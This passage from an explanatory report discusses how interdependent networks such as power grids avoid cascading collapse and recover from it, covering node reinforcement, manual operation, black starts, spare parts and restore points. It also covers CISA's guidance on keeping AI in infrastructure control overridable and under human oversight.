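| 60% | 0% | 4% |

Reinforcing nodes helps little after a small loss, but reinforcing enough of them replaces the sudden collapse with a steep decline. Yuan and colleagues prove that for two fully dependent random networks, the sudden collapse disappears once more than 17.56% of nodes are reinforced, whatever the average number of links. Their formula for larger systems gives a threshold of about 35% for three networks that all depend on each other. If only 80% of the nodes in two networks depend on a partner, reinforcing about 7% is enough with four links per node, and if half or fewer do, no reinforcement is needed.

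Another test of the idea used a map of a US power grid coupled to an artificial network, with 65% of nodes dependent. Reinforcing about 2% of the nodes removed the jump. This is encouraging, but 2% isn't a sound target for a utility, because the second network was artificial and the model leaves out overloads, which caused most of the line failures in Ohio.

Other researchers change the links instead. *Correlated network of networks enhances robustness against catastrophic failures* (Min and Zheng, 2017) found that coupled networks can avoid sudden collapse if most of the connections between them run from hub to hub. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein, 2018) proposes reconnecting isolated clusters to the giant component during the cascade. This is the reverse of islanding, and it suits a data network, which can reroute traffic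 by radio, much better than a power grid, where a new line takes years to build.

### Manual operation, restarts and spare parts

A plant can keep running through a software failure if its staff can operate it by hand, but few organisations can do this for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Some of the others could presumably keep up a reduced service. But manual operation also needs many more people, and when a fault hits every plant in a region, the plants can't lend each other staff.

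After a complete blackout, most power stations can't restart without outside electricity for their pumps and controls. A few can make a "black start" using batteries, diesel generators or falling water, and operators then use them to restart the others. Connections to neighbouring grids can also supply the electricity, which is another reason to keep them. Utilities have to maintain and test black-start equipment that they may not use for decades.

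Spare parts shorten recovery when replacements are slow to make. Suppose a utility loses one transformer a month and waits a year for each new one. On average, 12 are out of service. With spares that take two weeks to install, the average is about half a transformer. But a burst of failures can exhaust a stock chosen for ordinary failures. If the utility has five spares on hand and eight transformers fail in one storm, three of them still take a year to replace.

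Restore points, which are saved copies of a working system, serve as spares for software. After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft observed that organisations with recent restore points recovered faster, and that virtual machines in data centres were among the quickest to recover. It has since added a tool that can remotely repair computers that fail to start. Staff had to visit many of the affected computers in 2024, so remote repair could shorten the next recovery considerably if the faulty update leaves the tool and the network connection working.

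### Can AI speed up repairs?

AI could reduce the number of parts out of service at once by shortening each repair. If finding a fault takes six hours and fixing it takes two, an AI that finds it in one hour cuts the total from eight hours to three. In Ohio in 2003, a separate system that compared FirstEnergy's accurate measurements with its silent alarms might have warned the operators before the second line failed.

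AI could also help by predicting failures. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, describes a fictional utility that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. With that warning, the utility could repair each generator while the others were running, so a possible burst of failures would become a series of planned outages.

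AI diagnosis helps less when something else delays repairs, such as flooded roads. Slow access seems to have caused many of the repair delays around Houston in 2019. CISA warns that faults in an AI can be hard to explain, which lengthens recovery, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. An AI repair tool is therefore most useful if it runs separately from the equipment it diagnoses and engineers still practise without it.

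### What do rules and proposals ask for?

CISA's guidance, from December 2025, gives the most specific advice on AI in infrastructure control. It asks operators to:

- make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control;
- limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop;
- keep the power to switch off AI features that a supplier has built into its products;
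- ask suppliers whether those products can work without a constant internet connection;
- train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors.

It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The fallback to traditional automation is probably the most valuable item for fast failures, because a human in the loop could not have followed events in the last minutes of the 2003 blackout, let alone approved a response.

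The guidance is voluntary and addresses each operator separately, so a hundred water companies could follow it and still all depend on the same model. Microsoft's rules for security companies come closer to addressing a shared fault because they control how updates reach everyone, but they apply only to products for Windows.

ARI (2026), an American policy group, wants the government to treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, partly because existing rules don't adequately manage sector-wide risks. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) focuses on keeping data centres running so that their failure doesn't cascade into other systems. That would help in an outage but not with a faulty AI, which a reliable data centre would keep running.

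*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in November, covering basic security, AI-assisted defence, and resilience during disruption. That month the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a trade group, told chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how they would respond and recover (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

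Much of this advice is hard to follow in old plants. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's recommendations are good but 15 or 20 years late. He said operators can't easily replace many old control systems and can't even isolate some of them from the rest of the network without serious problems.

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators should build resilience into AI now, before changes become too costly. Germany's experience with solar power supports their argument. A manufacturer can vary a system's settings in the factory for almost nothing, but changing them after installation took years, at an estimated cost of hundreds of euros per system.
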